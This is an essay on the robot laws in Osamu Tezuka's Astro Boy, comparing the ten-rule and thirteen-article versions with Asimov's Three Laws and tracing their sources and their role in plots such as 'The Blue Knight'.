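# The robot laws in Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy and their use in Japanese robot ethics

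## Astro Boy, its robots and Asimov's Three Laws

*Astro Boy* (*Tetsuwan Atomu*, often translated as "Mighty Atom") is a science-fiction manga by Osamu Tezuka (1928–1989) about Atom, a boy robot who lives among humans in a future Japan. The robots in the series live under legislation called the robot law (*robotto-hō*), which writers on robot ethics often compare with the Three Laws of Robotics that the American author Isaac Asimov devised for the robots in his own fiction. Asimov wanted to answer a stock plot in which machines destroy their makers, while Tezuka, by his own account, wanted to write about two kinds of being who do not understand each other.

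### The series and its hero

Atom first appeared in 1951 as a side character in *Ambassador Atom* (*Atomu taishi*), a serial in the boys' monthly *Shōnen*. Tezuka later recalled that his chief editor then suggested a new series with the robot as its hero, and wanted the robot to have human feelings and be someone readers could feel close to. That series, *Astro Boy*, began in the April 1952 issue. It ran until the magazine folded with the March 1968 issue, as the manga critic Fusanosuke Natsume records in *The Mystery Behind Astro Boy* (2022).

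Television brought the story to a much wider audience. According to *History*, the chronology on Tezuka's official website, the animated version ran for 193 episodes from 1 January 1963 to 31 December 1966, with an average audience rating of 25 per cent and a peak of 40.3. The American network NBC contracted for 52 episodes in 1963, and the series was shown in the United States as *Astro Boy*. In an article reprinted on Astro Boy World as *Fred Schodt* (2009), Frederik L. Schodt, who translated the manga into English, warns that the printed stories show the hero in a completely different light from the television series.

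The origin story begins on 7 April 2003. Dr. Tenma, the head of the Ministry of Science, has lost his son Tobio in a road accident, and he uses the ministry's knowledge and power to build a robot in the boy's likeness. He loves it as a son at first. But the robot does not grow, and Tenma becomes increasingly irritated with it and eventually sells it to a circus, where it is named Atom and has to work. Atom is legally property until Dr. Ochanomizu, Tenma's successor, intervenes. Ochanomizu believes that robots have rights as humans do, and he wins legal recognition of those rights, which frees Atom. He then builds Atom a robot family, and Atom enrols in the fifth grade of the local primary school.

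### A robot that judges for itself

Japanese readers in 1951 already knew many fictional robots, but few like Astro Boy. In *Vor Astro Boy* ("Before Astro Boy"), the historian of science Kenji Ito (2010) compared robots in prewar popular fiction with those in manga from the Allied occupation of 1945–1952. He found many of these manga in a collection that the occupation's censors had built up.

Ito finds two main kinds of robot in fiction from before the war. One was a machine with a powerful body and little or no mind. The other could think much as a human being does, but was an organic creature with synthetic tissues, like the robots in *R.U.R.* (1921), the play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek from which the word "robot" comes. The novelist Jūza Unno wrote about both kinds. His Anetto, in a story of 1937, has artificial organs and the body of a young woman. His Mister F, in a novel of 1939,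 is the mechanical double of a Japanese boy, which a Russian scientist brings to Japan for secret operations. Mister F has no personality and runs amok when he breaks. Ito acknowledges some exceptions. Unno's Princess Olga (1940–41) is a highly intelligent machine with vacuum tubes and an electric brain, though she cannot form friendships. Writers of comic stories could also give robots almost any ability, because nobody expected the engineering to be realistic.

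Most robots in the occupation manga were still unintelligent. Robot Number One, for example, is a hundred times as strong as a man but far less intelligent. However, robots now helped the hero more often than they helped his enemies. The robot most like Atom is Perii, from Fukujirō Yokoi's *Fushigina kuni no Putchaa* (*Putchaa in Wonderland*), which began in 1946. A scientist builds Perii for a woman who has lost her child in a train accident. Perii passes for a human boy, has 100,000 horsepower by mistake, and cannot do wrong, because his maker has given him an awareness of good values only. Atom has the same horsepower and a similar origin. Ito describes Atom as a robot with a will of his own, who can tell right from wrong and does only what is right.

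*Ambassador Atom* puts that ability to use at once. Refugees from a destroyed planet, who look almost exactly like humans, settle on Earth. Tenma fears that food will run short and sets up a secret organisation to murder them, and the refugees retaliate by bombing cities. When a human friend asks Atom whether he would attack those responsible for the destruction, Atom leaves the aliens alone and destroys the Science Ministry. Atom, who is neither human nor alien, then negotiates a truce that ends the war.

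Yuki Tanaka, in *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu* (2010), contrasts Atom with Gigantor (*Tetsujin 28-gō*), a rival robot hero of the 1950s. Gigantor obeys whoever controls him, so a change of operator can turn him from hero to villain. Atom thinks for himself, and when other robots rebel against humans he often cannot decide whose side to take. A law addressed to robots, like the one in *Astro Boy*, presupposes robots that can think for themselves as Atom does, since a sensible law for a machine like Gigantor would bind the operator. Atom is still a machine, however. Natsume recalls how much it pained him as a child to see a villain's gun blow open Atom's chest hatch in a 1958 story and Atom freeze like a wooden doll.

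Ito attributes Atom to optimism about science. Computers were almost unknown in Japan when the character appeared, so familiarity with real thinking machines does not explain him. Many Japanese believed that they had lost the war because their science was inferior, with the atomic bomb as the best proof, and atomic energy came to stand for a science that could do anything, including create intelligent robots. Ito also points to *Pinocchio*, which Tezuka had seen on stage in his home town of Takarazuka, and takes Atom's resemblance to the story as a sign that the idea of an autonomous robot came from the West. He adds that animism is common in European children's literature as well as in Japanese.

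That last remark is evidence against the popular view that Japanese people accept robots because their animist tradition finds spirit in natural and made things. If Ito is right, animism is not needed to explain Atom. But his account of the intelligent machine with a moral sense rests mainly on two characters, Perii and Atom, and Tezuka's earlier robot Mitchii, in *Metropolis* (1949), is an organic being who leads a revolt against humanity. Ito acknowledges that Tezuka was not a simple optimist, and Tanaka counts a deep scepticism towards science among the main features of Tezuka's work.

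### Tezuka and the occupation

Tezuka said in the newspaper *Tokyo Shimbun* in 1967 that *Astro Boy* was really about the misunderstandings and problems that might arise between humans and robots. He denied that he had ever meant to write about "a glorious scientific civilization". He said the inspiration came at the end of the war, when a group of American soldiers beat him because he could not make himself understood in English. Schodt's book *The Astro Boy Essays* (2007) brought the statement to English readers, and the critic Bill Benzon quotes the book in New Savanna's *The Robot as Subaltern* (2023).

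Accounts of the incident differ. Tanaka describes a single soldier, who was tearing up a picture Tezuka had drawn to sell to the troops when Tezuka tried to stop him. The Japan Times' *My seminal link with manga god Osamu Tezuka* (2012) describes a drunken GI. Tezuka also had very different memories of Americans. In a 1976 essay, he described a Black soldier named Joe, who heard him playing Mozart on a piano in Osaka in the spring of 1946, answered with an aria from *The Marriage of Figaro*, and later brought him a huge pile of American comic books. Tezuka wrote that this friendship made him decide to become a manga artist. The Comics Journal's *Tezuka Osamu and American Comics* treats this as one of his many origin stories and cautions that he was recalling the occupation some thirty years later.

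It would therefore be unwise to rely on the details of the beating. The theme of failed communication has better support, since it already appears in strips that Tezuka drew between January and March 1946. Their hero, a little Japanese boy called Ma, spends time with American servicemen, does not understand the handshake, and cannot tell when the letter A is upside down.

Benzon goes further than Tezuka did and reads the robots as the occupied Japanese and the humans as the occupying forces. He notes that *Astro Boy* began in April 1952, the month the occupation ended, and he also points to the plots. In "Robot Land", robot slaves manufacture weapons underneath a theme park. In "The Death Balloon", a mayoral candidate with an anti-robot platform is behind a string of explosions. In "A Robot President", Atom has to protect an elected head of state from enemies who want to destroy him because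 he is a robot. Atom is the most powerful figure in the stories, yet he cheerfully obeys his two adult mentors, and all three repeatedly declare both that robots are the equals of humans and that robots exist to serve them. Benzon calls this position "subaltern", meaning subordinate in a world that others run.

Benzon suggests that the robots stand for the Japanese and the humans for the Americans, and this should be treated as no more than a suggestion. Tezuka's 1967 statement gives it some support, but he spoke there of humans and robots and did not say that either represented Japan. The reading also requires Japanese characters to stand for Americans, since Atom's first owner is a Japanese official and the schoolmates who tease him for being a robot live in Japan. A commenter on Benzon's post raised a more awkward point, that Japan had itself been an imperial power with subject peoples.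 Benzon has a partial answer. Unlike the Japanese, the robots did nothing to bring about their subjection, and he thinks depicting the Japanese as robots let Tezuka tell his stories free of that history.

Tezuka also described a broader motive. Schodt quotes him as saying that some people always take offence at raw depictions of discrimination, and that making the victim a robot gave him "a lot more freedom". Schodt links the remark to stories about civil rights such as "The Tragedy of Bailey". This motive would apply to occupied Japan and to much else. Because an author who writes about discrimination has reason to invent unjust laws, the rules humans impose on robots in *Astro Boy* need not be rules that Tezuka recommends.

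### Asimov's Three Laws

Asimov did not use his rules this way. He began writing about robots at about the age of twenty, when the standard plot still followed *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, with a robot destroying the person who built it. Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes his complaint about this "dull hundred-times-told tale". Tezuka knew the plot too; according to Benzon, he read *R.U.R.* at the age of ten. Asimov called the attitude behind the plot the Frankenstein complex and defined it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots", a phrase cited in Aberystwyth University's account of technophobia.

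His reply was an engineer's. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, because people who make things give thought to the dangers. A robot is "simply another artifact", and its designers will build safeguards into it too. In slightly condensed form, the safeguards are these:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
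2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, so far as this conflicts with neither of the other two laws.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* traces the First Law on its own to the story "Liar!" (May 1941) and the full set to "Runaround" (March 1942). Asimov credited his editor, John W. Campbell, with formulating all three in a conversation in December 1940. Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's stories.

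Because the First Law overrides the Second, a robot must refuse an order to commit murder. The Second Law overrides the Third, so a robot must apparently let a human dismantle it, or even destroy itself on command, as long as this harms no human. It may defend itself, but not if doing so would injure a person. Clarke says that under the Second Law robots are to be slaves to humans.

Asimov's plots come from cases where this order causes problems. In "Runaround", the makers of an expensive robot have strengthened its Third Law, and it gets caught between priorities that are no longer clearly ranked. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear. Asimov later put the Zeroth Law above the other three. It extends the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, which a robot must neither injure nor leave unprotected. He hinted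 at it in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where vast machines do slight harm to individuals for the general good, and stated it in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). A robot that puts humanity first may have grounds to injure a particular human being, which the First Law had ruled out.

In Asimov's stories, designers build these laws into the circuits of a robot's "positronic brain", the fictional organ with which it thinks. By contrast, the robot law in *Astro Boy* is the law of a country. Clarke quotes the psychologist Neil Frude as saying that people can break a country's laws, whereas the circuitry physically prevents a robot from breaking Asimov's.

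## What the robot laws say and where the text comes from

The robot law of *Astro Boy* exists in at least two versions. English-language writers usually cite a list of ten rules, while the Japanese commentator Jun Okumura describes an act with thirteen articles. The two overlap but order their provisions differently, and one of the thirteen articles grants robots a freedom that the ten rules don't include.

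### The ten-law list

TV Tropes' *Three Laws-Compliant*, an entry in a wiki about storytelling conventions, has a full text of the list. In paraphrase, the rules are these:

1. Robots have to serve humankind.
2. They must not kill people or do them harm.
3. A robot must address the human who made it as "father".
4. It may make anything except money.
5. It may go abroad only with permission.
6. A male robot may not become female, nor a female robot male.
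7. No robot may alter its face and so become another robot.
8. A robot that began as an adult may not become a child.
9. When a human has taken a robot apart, other robots may not put it back together.
10. Robots must not destroy people's homes or tools.

The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson also translated the ten rules and notes that her version differs in parts from the one in Schodt's *The Astro Boy Essays*. An argument about the law should therefore not depend on a single English word.

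The first rule requires robots to serve humankind in general, but it doesn't specify an owner, employer or official who can give orders on humankind's behalf. The second rule is more definite. It bans killing and harming, with no exception for self-defence, defence of someone else or acting under orders.

Four rules deal with family and identity. A robot must keep the same sex and face, and an adult robot must remain an adult, though the list doesn't forbid rebuilding a child robot such as Atom as an adult. The list includes no reasons for these rules, but they may have a practical purpose, since the police would have trouble with a robot that could change faces. A robot must also call its maker "father", which gives it a place in something like a family but puts no duty on the maker. Under this rule, Atom would still have to call Tenma father, even though Tenma built him and then sold him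 to a circus.

The remaining four rules limit where robots may go and what they may do with things. The travel rule requires permission but does not specify who grants it. The rule about money probably concerns counterfeiting rather than wages, because it is an exception to a general freedom to make things. The ban on destroying homes and tools extends the protection of human bodies to human belongings. It is unclear whether a human-owned robot counts as one of these tools, which could matter a good deal because robots in the series fight one another.

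Perhaps the harshest of the ten rules forbids robots to reassemble a robot that humans have scrapped. It applies only to robots, so a human may still repair a robot that another human has dismantled.

### The thirteen-article version

In *The Meaning of Robots*, Okumura (2014) quotes three provisions of a "13-article Robot Act". Okumura, a former official who worked mainly at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, brings up the act because he doubts that Japanese and Western attitudes to robots ever differed as much as people say.

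Article 1 states that robots "have been created to make humans happy". Article 11 declares that all robots are free and have the right to live freely as equals, but "only insofar as it serves the purpose". Okumura does not say which purpose. The obvious candidate is the human happiness of Article 1. If so, robots are free only as far as human happiness allows. A robot that wanted to leave its job in a mine, for example, would apparently have to stay if its leaving would make the mine's customers worse off.

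The third provision comes immediately after the grant of freedom, and Okumura calls it draconian. A robot that leaves its country and acts without permission from the Ministry of Robots faces "indefinite suspension of energy replenishment or disassembly". Suspending its energy resembles imprisonment, though the robot would presumably be unconscious, and disassembly is closer to execution.

Both versions open with a statement of what robots are for, and both control foreign travel. But the ten-law list has no article on freedom or equality and no penalties. The thirteen-article version may well also contain rules on fathers, faces and money, since Okumura had no reason to quote all of it in a short essay. He also doesn't quote a ban on harming humans, although the manga has one.

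### Where the two texts come from

The ten-law list has been available in English since at least 1988. In *On the Anticipation of Ethical Conflicts between Humans and Robots*, Krebs (2006) takes his account of the ten laws from a book Schodt published that year, and mentions the rules on injuring humans, leaving the country and changing gender. Later writers often cite *The Astro Boy Essays* for the list, which came out almost twenty years after Schodt's 1988 book.

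For the Japanese text, Robertson cites a collection of Mushi Production documents published in 1977 and covering 1962 to 1973. Mushi Production was Tezuka's own animation studio, as the University of Texas site Professor Latinx notes, and it made the television series of 1963–1966. The source is surprising because people usually describe the laws as coming from the manga. Someone at the studio may have drawn up the list for the television series, perhaps to keep the scripts consistent, after the manga had been running for ten years. That is only a guess. The studio could equally have copied the rules from the manga, or Tezuka could have written them himself for both.

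The source of the thirteen-article version is less well documented. Okumura's essay links to a Japanese web page and gives no chapter, volume or year. His quotations include article numbers and mention a ministry, so they are unlikely to be a loose summary of the ten rules. But whoever wrote the web page could have compiled the articles from several stories, which would make the numbered act partly a reader's reconstruction.

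TV Tropes gives no source for its list of ten rules, and its entry is inconsistent about which rule comes first. Just before the list, it gives the first law as "Robots exist to make people happy," which is close to Okumura's Article 1, but the first rule in the list is the duty to serve humanity. Contributors seem to have combined material from both versions without noticing that they disagree.

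The entry is no more reliable on Tezuka's motives. It suggests that he probably developed his rules independently of Asimov, but also that he disliked Asimov's laws, because they implied that a sentient robot could not be a person, and devised his own. If he wrote his rules in reaction to Asimov's, he did not develop them independently. The second claim would be important if true, but the entry supports it only with the word "reportedly".

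The ten rules cannot simply be the first ten of the thirteen articles, because foreign travel comes fifth in the list but after the grant of freedom in Article 11 in Okumura's version. Translation might explain the difference between serving people and making them happy, but it is unlikely to explain a missing right or penalty. One version may still be a rearranged selection from the other, or both may draw on articles scattered through the manga.

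The evidence does not settle which of these is right. It also does not show which chapter first included an article of the law, whether Tezuka wrote the ten rules himself, or whether all thirteen articles ever appeared together in the manga. Nothing here supports dating either text to the start of the series in 1952.

There may never have been one definitive text. The law changes within the fiction, so Tezuka had little need to keep its articles the same for sixteen years. The changes begin with the recognition of robot rights that frees Atom from the circus. In "Mad Machine", which Krebs summarises, a robot politician demands a day off work for robots, called Machine Day. The robots win it, although human opponents threaten to plunge the country into chaos.

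### "The Blue Knight" and the ban on hitting humans

The ban on harming humans matters in the stories long before anyone quotes it. According to New Savanna, Atom has to put up with his classmates' bullying because robots cannot harm humans. Benzon adds that robots in these stories serve humans by nature, while special laws have to establish what humans owe to robots.

"The Blue Knight", which *Shōnen* serialised from October 1965 to March 1966, makes the ban a subject of dispute. According to *volume 19*, a detailed plot summary on the fan site Astro Boy Online, a robot boy named Tonto joins Atom's class, where a human classmate, Shibugaki, teases him. Knowing that the robot law forbids robots to hit humans, Shibugaki dares Tonto to hit him and strikes first, and Tonto hits back.

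The law protects the bully here, and Shibugaki relies on it. But Atom tells Tonto that he could have killed Shibugaki, however badly Shibugaki was treating him. A robot's punch is far more dangerous than a schoolboy's, so a ban with no exception for self-defence might be reasonable even in a society that regarded robots as equals, though it would be fairer if someone also stopped Shibugaki.

The scene also shows that a robot can break the rule, though the series is not entirely consistent about this. When Ochanomizu discusses the incident with Mustachio, Atom's teacher, he recalls an earlier robot named Atlas, the first on record to hurt humans deliberately, who had a device called the Omega Factor inside him. This suggests that most robots have some built-in restraint. Yet Shibugaki's dare refers to the law, and Tonto seems to need no special device to ignore it.

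Tonto turns out to be the Blue Knight, an armoured rebel who rides a flying robot horse. He wants to destroy the robot law and found a nation where robots are free. He attacks mines with robot workers and factories that turn old robots into scrap. He does not mind if humans die in these attacks, and he destroys robots who defend them. Atom will not allow innocent people to be killed, so he refuses to join the Blue Knight.

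The authorities' actions then change Atom's mind. Count Burg, who is hunting the Knight, finds that the Knight's sword shocks some robots and not others. He concludes that any robot that can hold it is dangerous, and the police start testing every robot and sending those that get no shock to the scrapyard. Ochanomizu objects, but the police overrule him. The test clears Atom, his sister Uran and his brother Cobalt, but not their parents. Atom looks for Ochanomizu, whom Burg has secretly locked up, then frees his parents by force and takes the family to the Knight's camp in the mountains. This part of the plot includes no legal remedy, even though Ochanomizu had won legal rights for robots years before. The robots face destruction for how they are built, without anyone having to show that they have harmed a person.

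Atom nevertheless keeps to the ban on killing. When the Knight defeats Burg's army and prepares to execute the captured soldiers, Atom fights him. Dr. Los, the Knight's creator, arrives to explain his past. The Knight throws a spear at him, and Atom is destroyed intercepting it. Atom has by then broken with the police and joined an armed rebellion, so he no longer has much reason to respect the law. His refusal to let humans die seems to rest on his own conscience.

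The Knight, an adult male robot, breaks the ten-law list's rules on sex, face and age because he can become a woman or a small boy, with a different face each time. Los built him as an adult named Blue Bon, and later built a sister, Maria, and a little brother, the original Tonto. Burg married Maria, beat her when she objected to his whipping his robot servants, and later smashed both her and Tonto. Los could not bear to throw their bodies away, so he altered Blue Bon, without telling him, so that he could turn into either of them.

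Astro Boy Online does not make this connection, and Tezuka may not have had those rules in mind. Still, the rules seem less arbitrary given a plot in which Atom meets the same robot with two different faces. The story also falls within the years the Mushi Production collection covers. Someone could have compiled the list from stories like this one, or Tezuka could have drawn on an existing list when he invented Blue Bon.

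The Slings and Arrows' *Astro Boy Volume 19*, a review of the English edition, describes the laws in this story as protecting humans while making robots slaves, without "any freedom of thought or movement". Both versions of the law restrict movement, but neither the ten rules nor the articles that Okumura quotes mention thought, and the Blue Knight evidently thinks freely.

In his introduction to the volume, which the review summarizes, Tezuka recalled being pressured in 1965 to make Atom darker and angrier to suit the mood of the time. He reluctantly did so in the sequel, "Astro Boy Reborn", and found that readers disliked the change as much as he did. These stories are therefore good evidence that a plot could be built around the law by the mid-1960s, but they may be a poor guide to how readers encountered it in the 1950s.

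### Fathers, borders and orders

"Astro Boy Reborn", which ran from March to May 1966, tests the rule about fathers. Ochanomizu fails twenty-three times to repair Atom and calls in Tenma. In return for his help, Tenma demands ownership of Atom and wants Atom's robot family scrapped. The robot parents offer to accept this for Atom's sake. Once Tenma has revived and modified him, Atom declares the laboratory a place for robots only, drags both men outside and refuses to call Tenma his father. Under the ten-law list, he has no right to refuse. Ochanomizu tells him that he has a true family of robots, locked in the ministry's warehouse, and Atom sets off to free them. The story contrasts this family with the kind in the list, which is based only on who built whom.

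The travel rule is central to a story that Krebs cites by its German title, "Die Geistermaschine" ("The Ghost Machine"). A criminal threatens Ochanomizu abroad, and Atom has to leave the country in secret to save him. The rule in the ten-law list has no exception for emergencies. Under the thirteen-article version, Atom could lose his energy supply or be taken apart for the rescue. Krebs regards this as one of several plots in which a robot must choose between obeying the law and breaking it for a higher moral good.

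Other robots in the series are worse off than Atom. According to Krebs, they recognise when humans misuse them for criminal or military ends, but the robot laws prevent them from defending themselves, so they become victims. He also finds robots in "The Greatest Robot on Earth" who refuse immoral orders. These observations are compatible because a robot can refuse an order without attacking the person who gave it, and the ten-law list contains no explicit duty to obey individual orders, although a strict official might read one into the duty of service.

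### *Pluto* and other adaptations

Naoki Urasawa's manga *Pluto*, which began in 2003, retells "The Greatest Robot on Earth" as a murder mystery. According to EBSCO's article on the manga, it centers on Gesicht, a robot detective who investigates the killing of other robots and uncovers links to a past war. The robot laws still apply in this world, but TV Tropes reports that a very small number of robots, including the protagonist, can override them.

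That makes a violation much rarer than in "The Blue Knight", where a robot schoolboy hits a human in a playground quarrel and hundreds of robots take up arms. It also suits a detective story, because a human victim would leave very few robot suspects. But nearly every fictional code for robots bans harming humans, so the ban in *Pluto* does not show whether Urasawa was working from the ten rules or the thirteen articles.

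Screen versions make further changes. In the animated series of the 2000s, the Blue Knight has a different past and a happier ending. He leads his followers to found their nation on another planet, and so escapes the robot law without having to overthrow it. According to TV Tropes, the robots in the 2009 film *Astro Boy* obey Asimov's Three Laws, except for Zog, who dates from fifty years before the laws became compulsory.

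## How the robot laws differ from Asimov's

Tezuka's and Asimov's laws both forbid robots to harm humans and require robots to serve them, which is why the makers of the 2009 film could put Asimov's laws into Tezuka's world. The two codes differ on most other points, though probably not because Tezuka was correcting Asimov. *Materials of Imagination* (Kemiksiz, 2019), a study of Japanese humanoid robots, cites Schodt's report that Tezuka had apparently never read Asimov. Tezuka could still have heard of the Three Laws, but the report counts against the TV Tropes story that he disliked them and wrote his own in response.

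### Statute and circuitry

Asimov's robots need no police or penalties because their laws are built in. Kemiksiz points out that they cannot think of breaking the laws without risking fatal failure, and that a conflict between laws can leave a robot unable to function. A statute like the robot law in *Astro Boy* makes sense only for robots that can disobey. In the thirteen-article version, the penalty for a robot that goes abroad without permission is having its energy cut off, which would be pointless if robots were physically unable to go.

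The stories blur this contrast on both sides. In *Robots and Empire*, Asimov's telepathic robot Giskard has to break the First Law to save the Earth, and he reprograms himself to put humanity above individual humans. In *Astro Boy*, Atlas's special device and the rarity of law-breaking robots in *Pluto* suggest that the ban on harming humans is built in, but Tonto's punch suggests otherwise. Perhaps most of Tezuka's robots have an inhibition that enough provocation can overcome, but the stories do not settle this. The travel rule cannot be part of Atom's circuits, because he leaves the country in secret in "The Ghost Machine".

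The difference in form also affects who can change the rules. A legislature can amend a statute, but in Asimov's stories the manufacturers control the wording of the laws and can even decide what "human" means. Clarke quotes a passage in which the laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be", and he mentions skin colour as one feature that a definition could use. A robot built with such a definition could kill most people without breaking the First Law.

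### Numbers and ranks

Asimov specifies which of his laws takes priority when two conflict. The ten-law list is numbered, but no clause gives one law priority over another. If the numbers were ranks, the duty to serve humankind would override the ban on killing, and a robot could kill someone if the death served humankind. Asimov deliberately allowed something similar with the Zeroth Law, but nothing suggests that Tezuka intended it.

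Tezuka's laws mostly do not need an order of priority, because nearly all of them are prohibitions, and a robot could obey every prohibition at once by doing nothing. Conflicts arise mainly between the duty to serve and a prohibition. Asimov's laws, by contrast, require a robot to rescue people, follow orders and protect itself, and it often cannot do all three at once.

Even an explicit ranking can fail, as Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to* (2017) explains using "Runaround". Two people on Mercury order a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch selenium. He retreats when a toxic gas near the selenium threatens to destroy him, goes back to obey the order once the threat recedes, and ends up going round in circles. A strict ranking would have sent him into the gas, because obedience comes before survival. However, his Third Law, which requires him to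 protect himself, has been strengthened enough to offset the order when he is near the gas. A robot under the ten-law list would not face this conflict, since the list includes no duty of self-preservation.

### Harm, orders and survival

Only Asimov's code covers harm that a robot lets happen. Asimov explored what would follow without that clause in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), where, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, modified robots lack it. In the story, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it was fast enough to catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. Letting go would break no law because the robot could still catch the weight, and not catching it would only be a failure to act.

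The wording of the ten-law list has the same gap. The gap may matter less there, because a court could judge the whole episode to be killing, whereas Asimov's robot applies its laws from one moment to the next. But a robot that watched a stranger drown would break no specific rule on the list, unless the court counted rescue as part of serving humankind.

The inaction clause also has a drawback, since it gives robots a reason to use force on people for their own good. Clarke cites Asimov's first robot story, in which Robbie snatches his young owner, Gloria, out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. He judges that to be the lesser harm. The ten-law list makes no allowance for lesser harms, so on a strict reading Robbie would have broken it if he had bruised her.

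The Three Laws require much more obedience than Tezuka's laws. The Second Law covers orders from human beings in general, and one of the stories Clarke quotes raises the question of whether that includes a child, an idiot or a criminal. Its robots agree to obey humans who are fit to give the order, and one robot eventually decides that his companion robot counts as human and is fitter than the others. The ten-law list has only a general duty of service, though Kemiksiz finds "another imperative for obedience" there. The rule about calling one's maker "father" gives that reading some support, if fathers in this society expect obedience.

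Asimov's Third Law requires a robot to protect itself, but this is hardly a right, since an owner would want the same of any expensive machine and a human can usually override it with an order. The ten-law list includes neither a duty nor a right of self-preservation. In the thirteen-article version, the right to live freely might imply a right to go on living, although the next provision allows robots that go abroad and act without permission to be disassembled.

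### Families, faces and money

About half of the ten-law list concerns matters that the Three Laws leave out: a robot's sex, age and face, what it calls its maker, where it may travel, and whether it may make money. Translations of the rules on sex and age differ. In Robertson's version, as Kemiksiz quotes it, male and female robots must never switch roles, and robots created as adults must never "act as children". The wording in TV Tropes forbids them to become the other sex or a child. An adult robot that played children's games might therefore break the rule in Robertson's wording, but not in the other. Robertson's version also lets a robot change its appearance with permission, which the TV Tropes version does not mention.

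Kemiksiz comments that the rules keep robots from perverting the normal roles of adult and child, man and woman. This reading fits Robertson's wording well but the other wording less well, since a ban on changing faces or bodies may exist only so that robots can be identified.

Asimov's robots can be bound by restrictions that his Three Laws don't mention. The Three Laws are a design specification, and ordinary law exists alongside them. Clarke notes that a character in Asimov's last full-length novel expects legal repercussions for having a robot dismantled without waiting for the courts. More importantly, the Second Law requires robots to obey humans, so an owner can add any missing restriction by ordering a robot, for example, to stay in the country, keep its face or call him "father".

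### Three cases

The following illustrative cases are not taken from either author's stories, though the first includes a rescue much like one in "The Ghost Machine."

Suppose a robot still waiting for a travel permit learns that someone abroad is in danger. Under the Three Laws, it must go if it can help, even if ordered to stay, because the First Law forbids allowing a human to come to harm and overrides the Second. The ten-law list forbids the journey. Its ban on harm does not require a rescue, so the only argument for going is the general duty to serve humankind, which the list does not rank against the travel rule.

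The thirteen-article version, as far as Okumura quotes it, is even stricter. The robot could argue that saving a life makes humans happy, as Article 1 intends, but the travel provision applies to any robot that "leaves its country and acts without permission", and a rescuer has to act. The robot can still choose to go and accept the punishment, a choice that a robot under Asimov's laws does not have.

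If an owner orders a robot to injure a neighbour, the robot refuses under both main codes. Asimov's robot refuses because the First Law comes before the Second. A robot under the ten-law list refuses because it may not harm people, and it has no explicit duty to obey its owner. The three provisions that Okumura quotes do not settle the case, because the robot cannot make both people happy if the owner would enjoy the injury and the neighbour would not.

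Clarke suggests a variant in which the owner threatens suicide unless the robot injures the neighbour. Asimov's ranking of the laws does not resolve this, because both choices could break the First Law. The robot would either injure the neighbour or, by refusing, perhaps allow the owner to die. It would have to find a third option, such as restraining the owner, or weigh one harm against the other. Under the ten-law list the robot can refuse, because the list has no inaction clause. That omission looks like a defect in the rescue case, but it makes this kind of blackmail much less effective.

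Neither code gives a robot much protection if a human orders another robot to attack it. Asimov's laws would require the second robot to obey, provided no human came to harm. The ten-law list would not require the attack, but it would not clearly forbid it either, unless the victim counted as a human's tool.

Finally, suppose that a robot wants to repair a friend that humans have scrapped. The Three Laws do not address this, so the robot may go ahead unless a human tells it to stop, and it must carry on if a human tells it to. The ten-law list forbids the repair, but its translations differ on which robots this covers. The TV Tropes version refers to a robot that a human has disassembled, and Robertson's refers to robots that humans have discarded. Only Robertson's wording clearly covers a friend left in one piece on a rubbish heap, while only the TV Tropes wording clearly covers one whose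 owner took it apart for cleaning and still wants it back.

If a human asks the robot to do the repair, the ten-law list conflicts with itself, because the robot would be serving a human by breaking a prohibition. The robot might have a better case under the thirteen-article version, because Article 11 gives it some freedom and none of the provisions that Okumura quotes prohibits repairs. The rest of the act could well prohibit them.

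### Robertson's household and Okumura's reply

In her 2018 book, Robertson argues that Tezuka's laws reflect and strengthen a kinship between humans and robots. As Kemiksiz reports it, the relationship depends on the "manner of their bonding" rather than on a difference between "species", and this bonding conforms to the "hierarchical structure of the *ie*", the traditional Japanese household. Kemiksiz adds that Asimov designed his laws to keep robots from dethroning humanity, whereas Tezuka wanted to ensure that robots were part of Japanese society. Robertson's wording does not imply equality, since a robot can belong to such a household at its lowest rank.

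The ten-law list partly supports her. Machines that stayed in a factory would not need rules about fathers, childish adults or changes of sex, so these rules assume that robots will live among people who care about identity. But only one of the ten rules mentions a family relationship, and several depend on whether one is a human or a robot. The rule against rebuilding scrapped robots is especially hard to fit into a household, since families do not normally treat their members that way.

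Tezuka's list also guards against dangerous machines. In *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, Barthelmess and Furbach (2014) accept Asimov's motive but object that his laws imply that robots are dangerous in general, because their makers have to install the laws to protect themselves. The same objection applies to Tezuka's ban on killing and his rule about homes and tools, though it may be weaker in *Astro Boy*, where a robot schoolboy could kill someone with a punch.

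Asimov's laws are safeguards, but he did not insist that humans stay on top. Kemiksiz quotes him as saying that if robots become intelligent enough to replace us, "I think they should", because humans have no divine right to the top rung. Kemiksiz objects that this still treats two intelligent species as rivals and leaves out coexistence and equality. This is a fair criticism of the remark, but it does not apply to everything Asimov wrote about robots.

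Okumura argues that the Robot Act in *Astro Boy* was "harsher than Asimov's Three Laws". He was responding to people working on robots whom he had heard argue that the Three Laws show that Westerners see robots as existing solely to serve, while Atom, built to replace a dead son and sent to school like any child, shows that Japanese people can live side by side with robots. Okumura adds that much of the drama in *Astro Boy* comes from the contradiction between Atom's personhood and his legal and social status, and that Western writers have also explored the humanity of artificial beings, as Asimov did in "The Bicentennial Man".

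The stories support his point about drama under either version of the law, for example in the bullying at Atom's school and the police tests in "The Blue Knight".

His point about Asimov is also sound. In "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), a household robot named Andrew wins his freedom in court, gradually replaces his mechanical body with an organic one, and finally accepts death so that the world will recognise him as human. Googe (2017) finds that Asimov's earlier robot stories also raise the question of what humans owe to the robots they make. These stories count against using the Three Laws to sum up Western attitudes. They are a weaker objection to Robertson, because her claim is about the codes, and Asimov wrote no laws about kinship.

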